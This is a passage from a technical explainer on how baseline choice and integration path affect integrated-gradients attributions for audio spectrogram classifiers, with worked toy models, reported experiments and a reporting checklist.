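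Another candidate from the image study, the valid image farthest from the original, is useful as a warning. It moves every value to whichever extreme is more distant. In a spectrogram, loud cells would fall to the floor and quiet ones would rise to the maximum. This would remove the bark's energy but leave its outline clearly readable as a quiet region surrounded by loud sound.

### Three different zeros in one transformer

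Sturmfels and colleagues observe that a vector of all zeros seems to be the common choice of baseline. For a normalised spectrogram, anyone who chooses it in order to represent silence gets something else, and the constants of the Audio Spectrogram Transformer show how far off it is. The feature extractor in Hugging Face's version subtracts the AudioSet mean and divides by twice the standard deviation, which is how the inputs end up with a standard deviation of 0.5:

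$$\hat S = \frac{S + 4.2677}{2 \times 4.5690}$$

Silence enters this formula at the floor. The transformer's front end uses TorchAudio, PyTorch's audio library, where it is installed. PyTorch's *Source code for torchaudio.compliance.kaldi* shows that the library raises every band energy to at least the machine epsilon before taking the natural logarithm. For ordinary 32-bit numbers, this epsilon is $2^{-23}$, or about $1.19 \times 10^{-7}$, and its logarithm is −15.94. Silence therefore reaches the network as

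$$\frac{-15.94 + 4.27}{9.14} \approx -1.28$$

A zero in the normalised spectrogram corresponds to a log energy of −4.27, which is 11.67 above the floor. One unit of natural logarithm is 4.34 decibels, so the difference is about 51 decibels, or 117,000 times the energy. A spectrogram of all zeros would correspond to a dull, steady roar rather than a hiss. All 128 bands have the same level, but the high bands are wider, so they contain less energy per hertz. The front end also boosts high frequencies before measuring them, so the original sound must have even less energy there.

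Padding introduces a third zero. The MindNLP library's port of Hugging Face's code pads short clips with zeros after taking the logarithm but before normalising. A log energy of zero is an energy of 1, which is 18.5 decibels above the dataset's average.

| What is set to zero | Log energy | Value the network receives | Level above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform samples | −15.94 | −1.28 | 0 dB |
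| Normalised spectrogram | −4.27 | 0 | 51 dB |
| Log-mel spectrogram before normalisation | 0 | 0.47 | 69 dB |

At 16,000 samples per second, even a full ten-second clip yields only 998 frames, so the last 26 of the 1,024 are padding. A network trained with the same padding has presumably learned to ignore it at the end of a clip, but this doesn't imply that it will ignore the padding value, 0.47, in the middle of one.

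The safest way to get the values for silence is to pass a silent waveform through the entire front end, as Shen and colleagues did. PyTorch's code also has a dither setting to check, which adds a little noise to the waveform. It is off by default, but when it is on, the values for silence lie above the floor and change from run to run.

The average level could still serve as a baseline, and it may well carry less information about some classes than silence does. The attributions would then compare the clip with continuous loud noise, and anyone who publishes them should say so.

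### Clips made entirely of fill

The level of a replacement signal can be calculated, but this doesn't show how a trained network will respond to it. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tests this response in three AudioSet classifiers: the Audio Spectrogram Transformer and two versions of a network from the PANNs family (Kong and colleagues), one trained with SpecAugment and one without. SpecAugment blanks out random stretches of time and bands of frequency during training, so that a network learns to manage without them. The transformer was also trained with SpecAugment, because it overfits without it.

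The test set had 50 clips from each of 22 classes, from bagpipes and frying food to heartbeats and whispering, which makes 1,100 clips. García-Peguinho and colleagues chose the classes for variety, so the averages below don't describe AudioSet as a whole. They replaced values in the short-time Fourier transform, before the mel filters and the logarithm, with one of three fills:

- Zero fill sets every value to 0, which the logarithm turns into the floor.
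- Mean fill gives each frequency its average magnitude over the clip, constant in time.
- Noise fill draws a random magnitude for every frequency and frame, scaled to the same average.

When the fill covered the whole clip, these labels came out on top. The numbers are mean probabilities, with the number of clips in brackets:

| Classifier | Zero fill | Mean fill | Noise fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with SpecAugment | Silence, 0.608 | Mains hum, 0.691 (857) | White noise, 0.466 (969) |
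| PANNs without SpecAugment | Silence, 0.327 | Buzzer, 0.216 (273) | White noise, 0.342 (618) |
| PANNs with SpecAugment | Music, 0.187 | Sine wave, 0.512 (295) | Static, 0.229 (348) |

Most of these labels describe the fill well. Zeros are silent, and a spectrum that never changes resembles a hum. The two louder fills, mean and noise, have the same expected energy at every frequency, because the noise magnitudes are drawn from a normal distribution whose variance is the square of the clip's average magnitude. They differ only in whether the level fluctuates, and that difference alone changed the transformer's top label from "Mains hum" to "White noise".

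The zero-fill column contains less evidence than the number of clips suggests. Zero-filling turns all 1,100 clips into the same input, so each classifier gives the same output for every clip.

Mean fill has the opposite problem, since it preserves part of each clip. The transformer gave "Mains hum" an average probability of 0.83 when the drone came from frying food, 0.78 when it came from a drum kit and only 0.14 when it came from bagpipes. For owls, its top label was "Sine wave", at 0.39. These differences could not arise if the fill had lost all information about the original. García-Peguinho and colleagues note that this makes it impossible to separate the effect of the fill from the effect of the original sound for any one clip.

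These results matter for IG, although the study did not use it. An IG baseline is a clip made entirely of fill, and the model's output on that clip is the $F(x')$ subtracted in the completeness equation. If someone explains the transformer's "Mains hum" label using the average spectrum as the baseline, the baseline alone may produce much of the score.

### Neutral compared with what?

García-Peguinho and colleagues conclude that none of the fills is free of information, because they expect an information-free input to give every label a logit of 0, or a probability of 0.5. This is an odd criterion for an AudioSet classifier, since a ten-second clip in which each of 527 sounds had an even chance of occurring would contain about 264 of them on average.

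The share of clips that carry each label, its base rate, is a better standard. By Bayes' rule, the logit for "dog" after hearing a sound $x$ should be

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{dog} \mid x) = \operatorname{logit} b + \ln \frac{p(x \mid \text{dog})}{p(x \mid \text{no dog})}$$

where $b$ is the base rate. A sound without information about dogs is equally likely with and without one, so the last term is 0 and the logit stays at its starting point. If 1% of clips contain a dog, that starting point is −4.6. An output of 0.5 would mean that the sound was 99 times as likely with a dog as without, which is strong evidence for a dog.

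Training pushes a network towards the same answer. Suppose it had to give one fixed probability $q$ for "dog" on every clip. Its expected cross-entropy loss, the usual penalty for such labels, would be $-b \ln q - (1-b)\ln(1-q)$, and this is smallest at $q = b$. (If the training oversamples rare classes, $b$ is the share in the oversampled data.)

The base-rate standard also suits IG better, because Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline with a near-zero score for the class being explained. With a baseline that scores 0.5, the attributions for a clip that scores 0.95 would add up to only 0.45, leaving more than half of the output unexplained.

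The transformer's fills fail the new standard too. An output of 0.691 for "Mains hum" could be the base rate only if more than two thirds of the training clips contained mains hum, and 0.608 for "Silence" is no more plausible. The PANNs network with SpecAugment is less clear. On zeros it gave 0.187 to "Music", one of the most common labels in AudioSet, and only 0.035 to "Silence". That might be close to what a network should return when its input carries no information. García-Peguinho and colleagues report only the top two labels for each condition, so the question remains open until someone compares all 527 outputs with the label frequencies.

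However, a recording could pass that comparison and still be a poor baseline. Like the altered microscope picture, a subtly altered recording of a bark could match the base rates even though it still contains the bark.

### Clips made partly of fill

When only part of a clip is masked, the network receives a mixture of sound and fill. To measure its response, García-Peguinho and colleagues divided the spectrogram into 25 rectangular blocks and kept or filled each one at random. They drew 32 masks for each of 300 sets of block boundaries, for a total of 9,600 masks per clip and about 95 million masked inputs over all clips, fills and classifiers.

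They treat the 527 logits as one point in space. Let $v_{\text{fill}}$ be the point for a clip made entirely of fill, $v_{\text{orig}}$ the point for the untouched clip, and $v$ the point for a partly masked one. The straight line from $v_{\text{fill}}$ to $v_{\text{orig}}$ is the axis, and the displacement $\Delta v = v - v_{\text{fill}}$ has a part along it and a part at right angles to it:

$$d = v_{\text{orig}} - v_{\text{fill}}, \qquad \tau = \frac{\Delta v \cdot d}{\|d\|^2}, \qquad d_\perp = \|\Delta v - \tau d\|$$

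The on-axis position $\tau$ is 0 for pure fill and 1 for the original. The off-axis share, $d_\perp / \|\Delta v\|$, averaged 41% to 53% for the transformer, depending on the fill, and 67% to 77% for the two PANNs networks.

These percentages sound worse than they are, because the on-axis and off-axis parts are perpendicular and their shares don't add up to 100%. By the Pythagorean theorem, a displacement with an off-axis share of 77% still has an on-axis share of about 64%, and one with an off-axis share of 41% has an on-axis share of 91%.

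More importantly, the off-axis share can be large when the fill does no harm at all. Take two invented cases with two labels each:

| | Logits, all fill | Logits, original | Logits, partly masked | $\tau$ | Off-axis share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, hum | −4, 0 | 4, −6 | 3, 1 | 0.5 | 71% |
| Dog, speech | −4, −4 | 4, 4 | 4, −4 | 0.5 | 71% |

In the "dog, hum" case, the mixture scores higher for "hum" than either the original or the pure fill, so the combination has produced evidence that neither had alone. García-Peguinho and colleagues worry about this kind of disturbance. In the "dog, speech" case, the mask covers the speech and leaves the bark, and the classifier correctly gives a lower score for speech and an unchanged one for the dog. Both cases have the same $\tau$ and the same off-axis share. Since AudioSet clips often contain several sounds, some of the 41 to 77% must be harmless,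 as in the second case, but the study doesn't separate the two kinds.

Comparisons between fills are more informative, because every fill went through the same masks. When the transformer received only 2.5% of the clip, the true label's logit moved 36% of the way from its value for pure fill to its value for the original clip under mean fill, and 52% under noise fill. When the masks kept more than three quarters of the clip and noise filled the rest, the logit rose on average above its value for the untouched clip, so replacing part of a recording with noise could strengthen the evidence for its correct label. The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern, because they are averages of ratios that become unstable when pure fill and the original clip give the label nearly the same logit.

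The off-axis distance also depends on how much of the clip a mask keeps. For the transformer, it mostly shrank as the masks kept more of the clip, but for both PANNs networks it was largest when about half remained. This matters for masking methods because they weight masks differently. LIME gives most weight to inputs close to the original, where the transformer's off-axis distance is small. KernelSHAP, which fits a linear model with weights taken from game theory, gives little weight to half-masked inputs and so suits the PANNs networks better. RISE weights all random masks equally, and with each block kept half of the time, most of them keep about half of the clip.

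Training on masked spectrograms with SpecAugment helped under zero fill but made little difference under mean or noise fill. The two PANNs networks compared had the same training data, but only one was trained with SpecAugment. Under zero fill, the average variation of the off-axis distance within a clip fell from 14.6 to 7.5 with SpecAugment, and the distance itself dropped sharply for heavily masked clips. García-Peguinho and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to ignore zeros. There is only one network of each kind, though, so differences between training runs may account for part of the gap.

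The suggestion also assumes that the zeros in training and in the test represent similar levels. The test inserts its zeros before the logarithm, so they become the floor. SpecAugment writes its zeros into the spectrogram, and the paper does not give their level. In the transformer's units, a zero would be 51 decibels above the floor if written after normalisation and 69 decibels above it if written just before. A network might learn to ignore flat patches at any level, but then mean fill, which is also constant in time, should have benefited more than it did.

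The off-axis changes that remained after SpecAugment were also harder to correct. Without SpecAugment, the PANNs network's off-axis changes under zero fill lay mostly in about eight directions among the 527 labels. The strongest direction accounted for 32% of their variance and stayed nearly the same however much of the clip the masks kept (average cosine similarity 0.95), so it might be possible to estimate that direction and subtract it. With SpecAugment, the changes spread over about 18 directions, the strongest accounted for 22% of the variance, and the similarity fell to 0.71. The transformer's strongest direction was stable under all three fills, but the transformer's off-axis changes also spread over 13 to 19 directions.

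The partial-masking results apply to IG less directly than the results for whole clips of fill. A mask leaves some blocks untouched and replaces others completely, with hard edges between them. IG's straight path changes all the values together, so halfway along it every value is the average of the bark and the baseline.

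## How the baseline changes integrated gradients scores

Suppose that a classifier recognises a bark only when a low and a high frequency band contain energy at the same time. The simplest model of this is

$$F(u,v) = uv$$

where $u$ is the energy in the low band and $v$ the energy in the high band. A clip with $u = 1$ and $v = 2$ gets an output of 2. For a baseline $(a, b)$, both gradients change evenly along the straight path, so the IG integrals have exact solutions:

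$$\mathrm{IG}_u = \frac{(1-a)(2+b)}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_v = \frac{(2-b)(1+a)}{2}$$

| Baseline $(a, b)$ | Output on the baseline | Low band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The first five baselines all have an output of 0, so they pass the near-zero check that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. In each case the two attributions add up to 2, as completeness requires, but the low band's attribution ranges from −1 to 2 depending on the baseline. The near-zero check and completeness are therefore not enough to single out one baseline.

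The attribution of −1 comes from a baseline with more low-band energy than the clip, such as a loud hum. Moving from that baseline to the clip reduces the low-band energy, which lowers the output. The clip's low-band energy therefore counts against the bark, even though the same energy counts for it when the baseline is silence.

The baseline affects the attributions in two ways. It sets how far each feature moves, and it also determines where on the path the program computes the gradients. Between the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0), nothing changes in the high band, which rises from 0 to 2 in both cases. Its attribution still doubles, because the gradient for $v$ is $u$, and $u$ averages 0.5 on the first path and 1 on the second. So changing the baseline in one band can change the attribution of another. (In a linear model the gradients are the same everywhere, and only the first effect remains.)

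In the last row, the baseline already has an output of 0.5, which leaves only 1.5 for the two bands to share.

### Pauses and the label "Silence"

Because of the factor $(x_i - x_i')$, IG gives a score of zero to any feature that has the same value in the clip and the baseline. With silence as the baseline, pauses therefore score zero even when the classifier depends on them. For example, the alarm of a reversing lorry differs from a steady tone only in its gaps, so a classifier needs the gaps to tell them apart. Let $e_1$ be the energy during a beep, $e_2$ the energy in the gap after it, and $F = e_1 - e_2$ the classifier's output. The output is 1 for the alarm, at $(1, 0)$, and 0 for silence and for a steady tone of any level.

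| Baseline | Beep | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Silence (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Steady tone at half level (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steady tone at full level (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Each of the three answers is correct for its own baseline. The alarm differs from silence during its beeps and from a full-level steady tone during its gaps.

Real gaps contain some background noise, which makes the silent baseline more misleading. If $e_2$ is 0.1, the gap scores −0.1 with the silent baseline and 0.9 with the full-level tone baseline. Anyone who saw only the silent-baseline map would conclude that the gap was evidence against the alarm, although the output would be 0 without the gap.

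The hardest case is the label "Silence", to which García-Peguinho and colleagues' transformer gave a probability of 0.608 on digital silence. If both the clip and the baseline are digital silence, every attribution is zero, so the map doesn't explain the 0.608. If the clip contains faint room noise and gets, say, 0.55, the attributions add up to −0.058. The map then mainly shows how the noise lowers the probability of "Silence", and doesn't show why that probability is so high.

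A baseline with sound in it avoids this. For example, let $e_1$ and $e_2$ now be the levels in the two halves of a clip, each between 0 and 1, and let the "Silence" score be $(1-e_1)(1-e_2)$. With steady noise at $(1, 1)$ as the baseline, integrated gradients attributes 0.5 to each half of a silent clip. For this label, a baseline's near-zero score therefore matters more than its lack of sound, and the attributions explain why the clip counts as silent rather than noisy.

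### Shifting the data without shifting the baseline

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) raised a more general objection in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They add a constant vector $m$ to every input of a network and compensate for it in the first layer. A first-layer neuron that computed $w^\top x + b_1$ gets the new constant

$$b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m$$

so that $w^\top(x+m) + b_2 = w^\top x + b_1$. All later activations, outputs and gradients stay the same. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the attributions should stay the same too, and call this requirement input invariance. IG with a baseline of zeros violates it, because the factor $x_i$ becomes $x_i + m_i$.

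They tested this on handwritten digits with a network of three layers of 1,024 units, which was 98.3% accurate. One version of the network took pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other took the same images shifted down by 1, so that values ran from −1 to 0. IG gave different maps for the two versions when the baseline was all zeros, but identical maps when it was a black image, defined as the lowest pixel value in the data, because that value had also moved down by 1. When they shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern instead, the checkerboard appeared in the IG maps for both baselines, since a baseline with the same value at every pixel can't match a shift that varies across the image.

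The black-image result also suggests the reply, which is that the baseline has to shift with the data. If the baseline moves from $x'$ to $x' + m$, then

$$(x+m) - (x'+m) = x - x'$$

and every intermediate input is the old one plus $m$, where the gradient is the same as before. IG is then unchanged for any constant shift, including the checkerboard, whose matching baseline is the old black image with the checkerboard added. So the experiment is a good argument against defining the baseline as a number, but it doesn't show that IG fails when people define it as a particular image or sound. It also doesn't settle which image or sound to use.

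Audio systems shift their inputs routinely. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer's normalisation subtracts a constant and then rescales. Take a linear model with a weight of 0.1 per unit of log energy, and a clip with a loud band at a log energy of 0 and a quiet one at −10:

| Baseline | Loud band | Quiet band |
|---|---|---|
| Silence before normalisation (−15.94) | 1.59 | 0.59 |
| Silence after normalisation (−1.28) | 1.59 | 0.59 |
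| Zero after normalisation | 0.43 | −0.57 |

If the baseline represents silence both before and after normalisation, normalising does not change the attributions. If the baseline stays at zero after normalisation, the quiet band's attribution changes sign, although the classifier and the clip are the same. Kindermans and colleagues point out that it is harder to identify how attributions vary with the baseline for audio than for images, because audio is difficult to inspect by eye.

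### Averaging over many baselines

If no single recording can stand for absence, one remedy is to use many and average the attributions. A feature then gets zero through the factor $(x_i - x_i')$ only if it has the clip's value in every baseline. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) turned this into a method called expected gradients in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*:

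$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $D$ is a collection of baselines, usually the training data. The program draws one recording from $D$ and one random position $\alpha$ on the path, computes a single gradient, repeats this $k$ times and takes the average. The attributions for each baseline satisfy completeness, so the exact attributions add up to $F(x)$ minus the average output over $D$. If a fifth of the training clips contain barks and score close to 1 for "dog", and the rest score close to 0, that average is about 0.2, and the attributions for a clip that scores 0.95 add up to about 0.75.

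With 200 baselines and 50 steps each, running IG in full from every baseline takes 10,000 gradient computations per label and clip. Expected gradients can take 200, but each baseline then contributes only one random point on its path. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports that, for the same number of samples, expected gradients comes less close to completeness than IG from one baseline. As with the number of steps $m$, it makes sense to double $k$ and check whether the map changes.

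The two-band model shows how far averaging the attributions can differ from averaging the baselines. The baselines $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$ both have an output of 0. The first gives attributions of −1 and 3, and the second gives 3 and −1, so the average attributions are 1 and 1. But the average of the two baselines is $(1, 2)$, which is the clip itself, so using it as the baseline makes both attributions zero. Averaging the attributions also has a weakness, since the result of 1 and 1 hides that each band's attribution changes sign between the two baselines.

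Erion and colleagues tested their method, expected gradients, on synthetic data with correlated features by keeping or removing the features that each method ranked highly. Expected gradients beat IG in 17 of 18 tests (binomial test, p = 0.00007). This p-value overstates the evidence because the binomial test assumes independent results, and the 18 tests were variations of one procedure on the same kind of data. The margins were also small. In one typical test, expected gradients scored 3.73 and IG 3.67, while plain gradients scored 0.10.

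We still have to choose $D$, and this choice matters as much as the choice of a single baseline did. For example, if $D$ is weak Gaussian noise centred on the clip, the average output over $D$ is almost $F(x)$, so there is almost no difference in output to attribute.

### Neutral baselines

Another remedy is to search for an input that gives a neutral model output. According to *FRInGe* (2026), Tan and colleagues argued that "no information" corresponds to maximum entropy in the model's output distribution. For a classifier that picks one of ten labels, this means a probability of 0.1 for each.

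For a classifier with a separate sigmoid per label, maximum entropy would mean 0.5 for every label. As with fills, the base rates $b_c$ are a better target, and the search becomes

$$x' = \arg\min_{z} \sum_c \big[-b_c \ln p_c(z) - (1-b_c)\ln\big(1-p_c(z)\big)\big]$$

where $p_c(z)$ is the probability of label $c$ on the candidate input $z$. Each step of the search takes one gradient computation, so a search of a few hundred steps costs more than IG itself.

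However, many inputs satisfy the condition. In the two-band model, every point with $u = 0$ or $v = 0$ has an output of 0. A search for the point closest to the clip would end at $(0, 2)$, which attributes the whole output to the low band, while a search that starts from a recording of a hum might end at $(1, 0)$, which attributes it all to the high band. In a network with 131,072 inputs, the solutions can vary far more, and some will be subtly altered recordings of barks. The search therefore needs a further condition, such as staying close to silence or to real recordings, which brings back the original problem of choosing a baseline.

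### Real recordings as a contrast

The third option is to pick a baseline that represents a specific alternative rather than absence. With a clip of a cough as the baseline, the attributions would explain why the input clip scored higher for "dog" than the cough did. On this reading, the answers in the first table are compatible, because each compares the input with a different baseline. The baseline $(1, 0)$ is a clip with the same low hum and an empty high band, so the high band accounts for all of the difference in score.

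Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to particle physics in *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*. Their network separates simulated collisions that produce hypothetical heavy quarks from ten kinds of ordinary background collision. They drew about 20 baselines from each background process, computed IG from all 200 for 5,000 quark events, and averaged the results. They compared these averages with the scores from a baseline of zeros. Zeros are a poor baseline for their data because some of the measured quantities can't be zero, and for others, such as angles, zero is a meaningful value.

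The baselines' feature rankings were compared by training new networks on only the top $k$ features from each. Networks trained on the averaged baselines' top features were more accurate until $k$ reached about 15, after which the choice of baseline hardly mattered. This is good evidence that the averaged baselines found features useful for the task, but weaker evidence that the original network relied on them, since a newly trained network can use features that the original ignored.

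For sound, the cleanest baseline is the same mixture without the bark, which is available for synthetic clips. All samples outside the bark are then identical in the clip and the baseline, so they get attributions of exactly zero, even if they contain the hum and the classifier relies on it. The total attribution still reflects this reliance. If the "dog" score is 0.95 with the bark and 0.90 without it, the attributions add up to only 0.05, and something other than the bark accounts for most of the score.

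Contrasts between ordinary recordings are harder to interpret because two clips rarely have their sounds at the same moments. If the baseline has a cough at second 2 and the input has a bark at second 6, second 2 may get a large attribution because the input has no cough there. Averaging over many baseline clips reduces this effect.

IG can also contrast two labels instead of two recordings, by explaining the "dog" logit minus the "cough" logit. Because IG is linear in the output, this map is the difference between the two labels' maps from the same baseline, and it still depends on the choice of baseline.

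| Remedy | What the attributions add up to | Gradient computations per label |
|---|---|---|
| One baseline or one contrasting clip | $F(x) - F(x')$ | $m$, e.g. 50 |
| $n$ baselines with a full path each | $F(x)$ − average of $F(x')$ | $nm$, e.g. 200 × 50 = 10,000 |
| Expected gradients | The same, approximately | $k$, e.g. 500 |
| Neutral baseline found by search | $F(x) - F(x')$ | Search steps + $m$ |

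### How large the effect is in practice

The clearest measurement comes from photographs. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lim and colleagues tested three baselines on 500 ImageNet images with a network called ResNet18. They scored the maps with DiffID, which subtracts the model's confidence as the top-ranked pixels leave the image from its confidence as they enter it, so higher is better. Besides IG, they tested guided IG and their own spectral IG, two methods that replace the straight path:

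| Method | Zero image | Mean colour | Blurred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Changing the baseline nearly doubled the score for IG. Each method had a different best baseline, so the table doesn't support recommending one baseline for all of them. The comparison between methods also depends on the baseline. Spectral IG scores more than twice as high as IG with a zero image as the baseline, but only 3% higher with a blurred image, and guided IG scores highest with the mean colour. A study that reports only one baseline can therefore credit a new method with an advantage that plain IG would have gained from a better baseline.

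These scores may partly reflect the test used. When *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared baselines on 1,000 images by removing the top-ranked pixels, training images and uniform noise did better than most. But the blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones. DiffID also measures only quality, so two baselines could produce quite different maps and get the same score.

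Brain recordings are closer to audio because they are also waveforms. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) trained a network to detect depression from 19 channels of electrical brain activity in 140 people. They ranked the channels by IG from two baselines and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if all pairs of channels are in the same order and −1 if all are reversed. They call the tau values "consistently high". It is not entirely clear which baselines they compared, because the methods section lists a zero signal and Gaussian noise, while the results refer to a zero signal and baselines specific to each subject.

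Even at face value, this is a weak test for audio maps. Šarčević and Frid took absolute values and averaged them over time, which removes sign changes, and a ranking of 19 channels has far less detail than a spectrogram. They also found that the attributions over time were comparatively unstable across subjects and training runs, and left them out of the main analysis. DeepSHAP, a related method that used 40 training samples as its reference, agreed poorly with the other methods in the study. Its tau values were 0.36 to 0.44, so roughly 30% of channel pairs were in a different order, whereas IG and Grad-CAM reached 0.93. The reference samples may partly explain this, but DeepSHAP also has different rules for passing scores back through the network.

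*Visualising and Explaining Deep Learning Models for Speech Quality Prediction* (Tilkorn, Mittag and Möller, 2021) reports a possible effect of the baseline in an audio model but does not measure it. The model, NISQA, predicts how listeners would rate the quality of transmitted speech. Tilkorn and colleagues applied IG and DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a reference input back through the network, to the 20 features that NISQA's convolutional part computes for each short segment of the spectrogram. They used an empty spectrogram as the baseline for both methods. In some cases the methods gave attributions to empty segments, and averaging over overlapping segments turned these into horizontal stripes. Tilkorn and colleagues think a poor choice of baseline is the most likely cause.

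If an empty segment had exactly the same values as the baseline, every difference between them would be zero, and so would every attribution. Because the "empty" segments received nonzero attributions, their values must have differed from those of the "empty" baseline, perhaps because of a floor or a normalisation step. Any audio study can check for this by explaining a silent clip from a silent baseline, which should produce a blank map.

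The same study has a second problem, which matching numbers wouldn't fix. Tilkorn and colleagues wanted a baseline in which the model can't detect any features, but one of the 20 features responds to the absence of a voice. An empty spectrogram has no voice, so this feature is presumably already active on the baseline, as with "Silence".

Tilkorn and colleagues used only one baseline. Dumpis and Virtanen, Buck and colleagues, and Shen and colleagues also each used some form of silence or zeros as a baseline. None of these studies shows how much an audio map would change with another baseline, and the ImageNet figures may not hold for audio.

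### Reporting baseline sensitivity in an audio study

An audio study can measure this for itself at moderate cost. With 50 steps, four single baselines take 200 gradient computations per label and clip. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Define each baseline as a sound, pass it through the whole front end, and publish the values that reach the network. Check that a silent clip explained from silence gives a blank map.
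2. Use at least silence, noise with the average spectrum of the training data, and a sample of real recordings without the label. For labels that depend on quiet or on pauses, add a steady sound at the level of the clip.
3. Report the model's output on every baseline, for the label being explained and for the labels that score highest. Readers can then see how much of the clip's score the attributions cover.
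4. Keep the clips, the output (logit or probability) and the time windows fixed. Check the completeness gap separately for each baseline, because one path may need more steps than another.
5. Sum the signed attributions within each window. For each pair of baselines, report the rank correlation between windows, the overlap between the top 10% of windows, and the share of windows that change sign. Give the median over clips and also the worst tenth, since an average can hide clips on which the baselines disagree completely.
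6. Repeat the noise baseline and the sample of recordings with new random draws. Differences between baselines mean little unless they are larger than the differences between draws.
7. Give any score for the quality of the maps once per baseline, and compare methods only on the same baseline.
8. State which findings hold for all baselines. If a finding holds for only one, name the comparison with it, for example "the gaps distinguish this alarm from a steady tone".

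## How the integration path changes the scores

Even with the baseline fixed at silence, many paths lead from silence to the clip. IG raises all features together, each at a constant rate. A program could instead restore the low frequencies before the high ones, or start from a blurred spectrogram and sharpen it. These paths pass through different intermediate inputs with different gradients, so they produce different attributions.

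A path method adds up gradients along any such route. Write $\gamma(\alpha)$ for the intermediate input at stage $\alpha$, with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$. The attribution of feature $i$ is

$$A_i^{\gamma}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\;\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\; d\alpha$$

The second factor is the rate at which feature $i$ changes along the path. On a straight line, this rate is always $(x_i - x_i')$, which gives the IG formula.

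For the two-band bark detector $F(u,v) = uv$, with silence at $(0,0)$ and the clip at $(1,2)$, four paths give four answers:

| Path | Low band $u$ | High band $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both bands together | 1 | 1 |
| Low band first | 0 | 2 |
| High band first | 2 | 0 |
| High band up to 4, then low band, then high band back to 2 | 4 | −2 |

If the low band rises first, the high band is still empty, so the gradient for $u$ is 0 and the low band gets no attribution. The high band then rises by 2 with a gradient of 1 and gets the whole output. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) describes this kind of example geometrically. If $u$ is on the horizontal axis and $v$ on the vertical one, the low band's attribution is the area under the path and the high band's is the area above it. The two areas fill a rectangle of area 2, so completeness holds for every path,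 but a suitable path can divide the output between the bands in any proportion.

### Axioms that narrow down the path

All path methods satisfy completeness and two other properties, linearity and dummy. Linearity requires that if a model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Dummy requires an attribution of zero for any feature that never affects the output. A theorem from economics comes close to showing that only path methods satisfy all three.

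In a 2004 paper on cost sharing, Eric Friedman proved that the methods satisfying completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods, in which no feature reverses direction along the path. In this setting, $F$ is the cost of a project, the features are the participants' demands, and the attributions are the amounts they are charged. His proof assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that no participant is charged a negative amount.

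Sundararajan and colleagues applied the theorem to neural networks, whose outputs can fall when a feature rises. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) had already listed falling outputs among the differences between attribution and cost sharing. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed that the theorem doesn't carry over to these networks. The last path in the table shows why. It satisfies all three axioms but gives the high band −2. No average of monotone paths could give a negative attribution here, because more energy in either band never lowers the output. Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem with a fourth axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative attributions whenever the output never falls on any monotone path from the baseline to the input. This axiom excludes the last path but none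 of the other three.

Scores can also be averaged over several paths. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages over every order in which the features could switch from baseline to input. For $uv$, it averages $(0,2)$ and $(2,0)$ to $(1,1)$, which matches IG. The two methods differ for $\min(u,v)$ at the input $(1,3)$. IG gives everything to $u$ because $u$ is smaller all along the path, while the Shapley value gives each band 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers seems somewhat subjective. Their practical objection to the Shapley value is stronger, because $n$ features have $n!$ orders.

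The 2017 paper adds a symmetry axiom to single out the straight line. If swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input, they must get equal attributions. Lerma and Lucas found that this isn't enough. They constructed a rule that satisfies the axiom but uses a straight line only when the two features have matching values, and a curve otherwise. The bands in the table end at different values, 1 and 2, so symmetry doesn't rule out any of the four paths. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) points out that there may be still more freedom in choosing a path for one particular function.

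Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, close the gap by adding an axiom called affine scale invariance. It requires attributions to stay the same when a feature is multiplied by a constant and shifted by another, with the baseline and model adjusted to match. The straight line is the only monotone path that satisfies both this axiom and symmetry. The idea of the proof is to choose units in which every feature goes from 0 to 1, so that the path from all zeros to all ones determines the shape of every other path. All features on that path have the same start and end, so symmetry requires them to move together. In the two-band example, doubling the unit for the high band turns the clip into $(1,1)$, and symmetry then requires equal shares.

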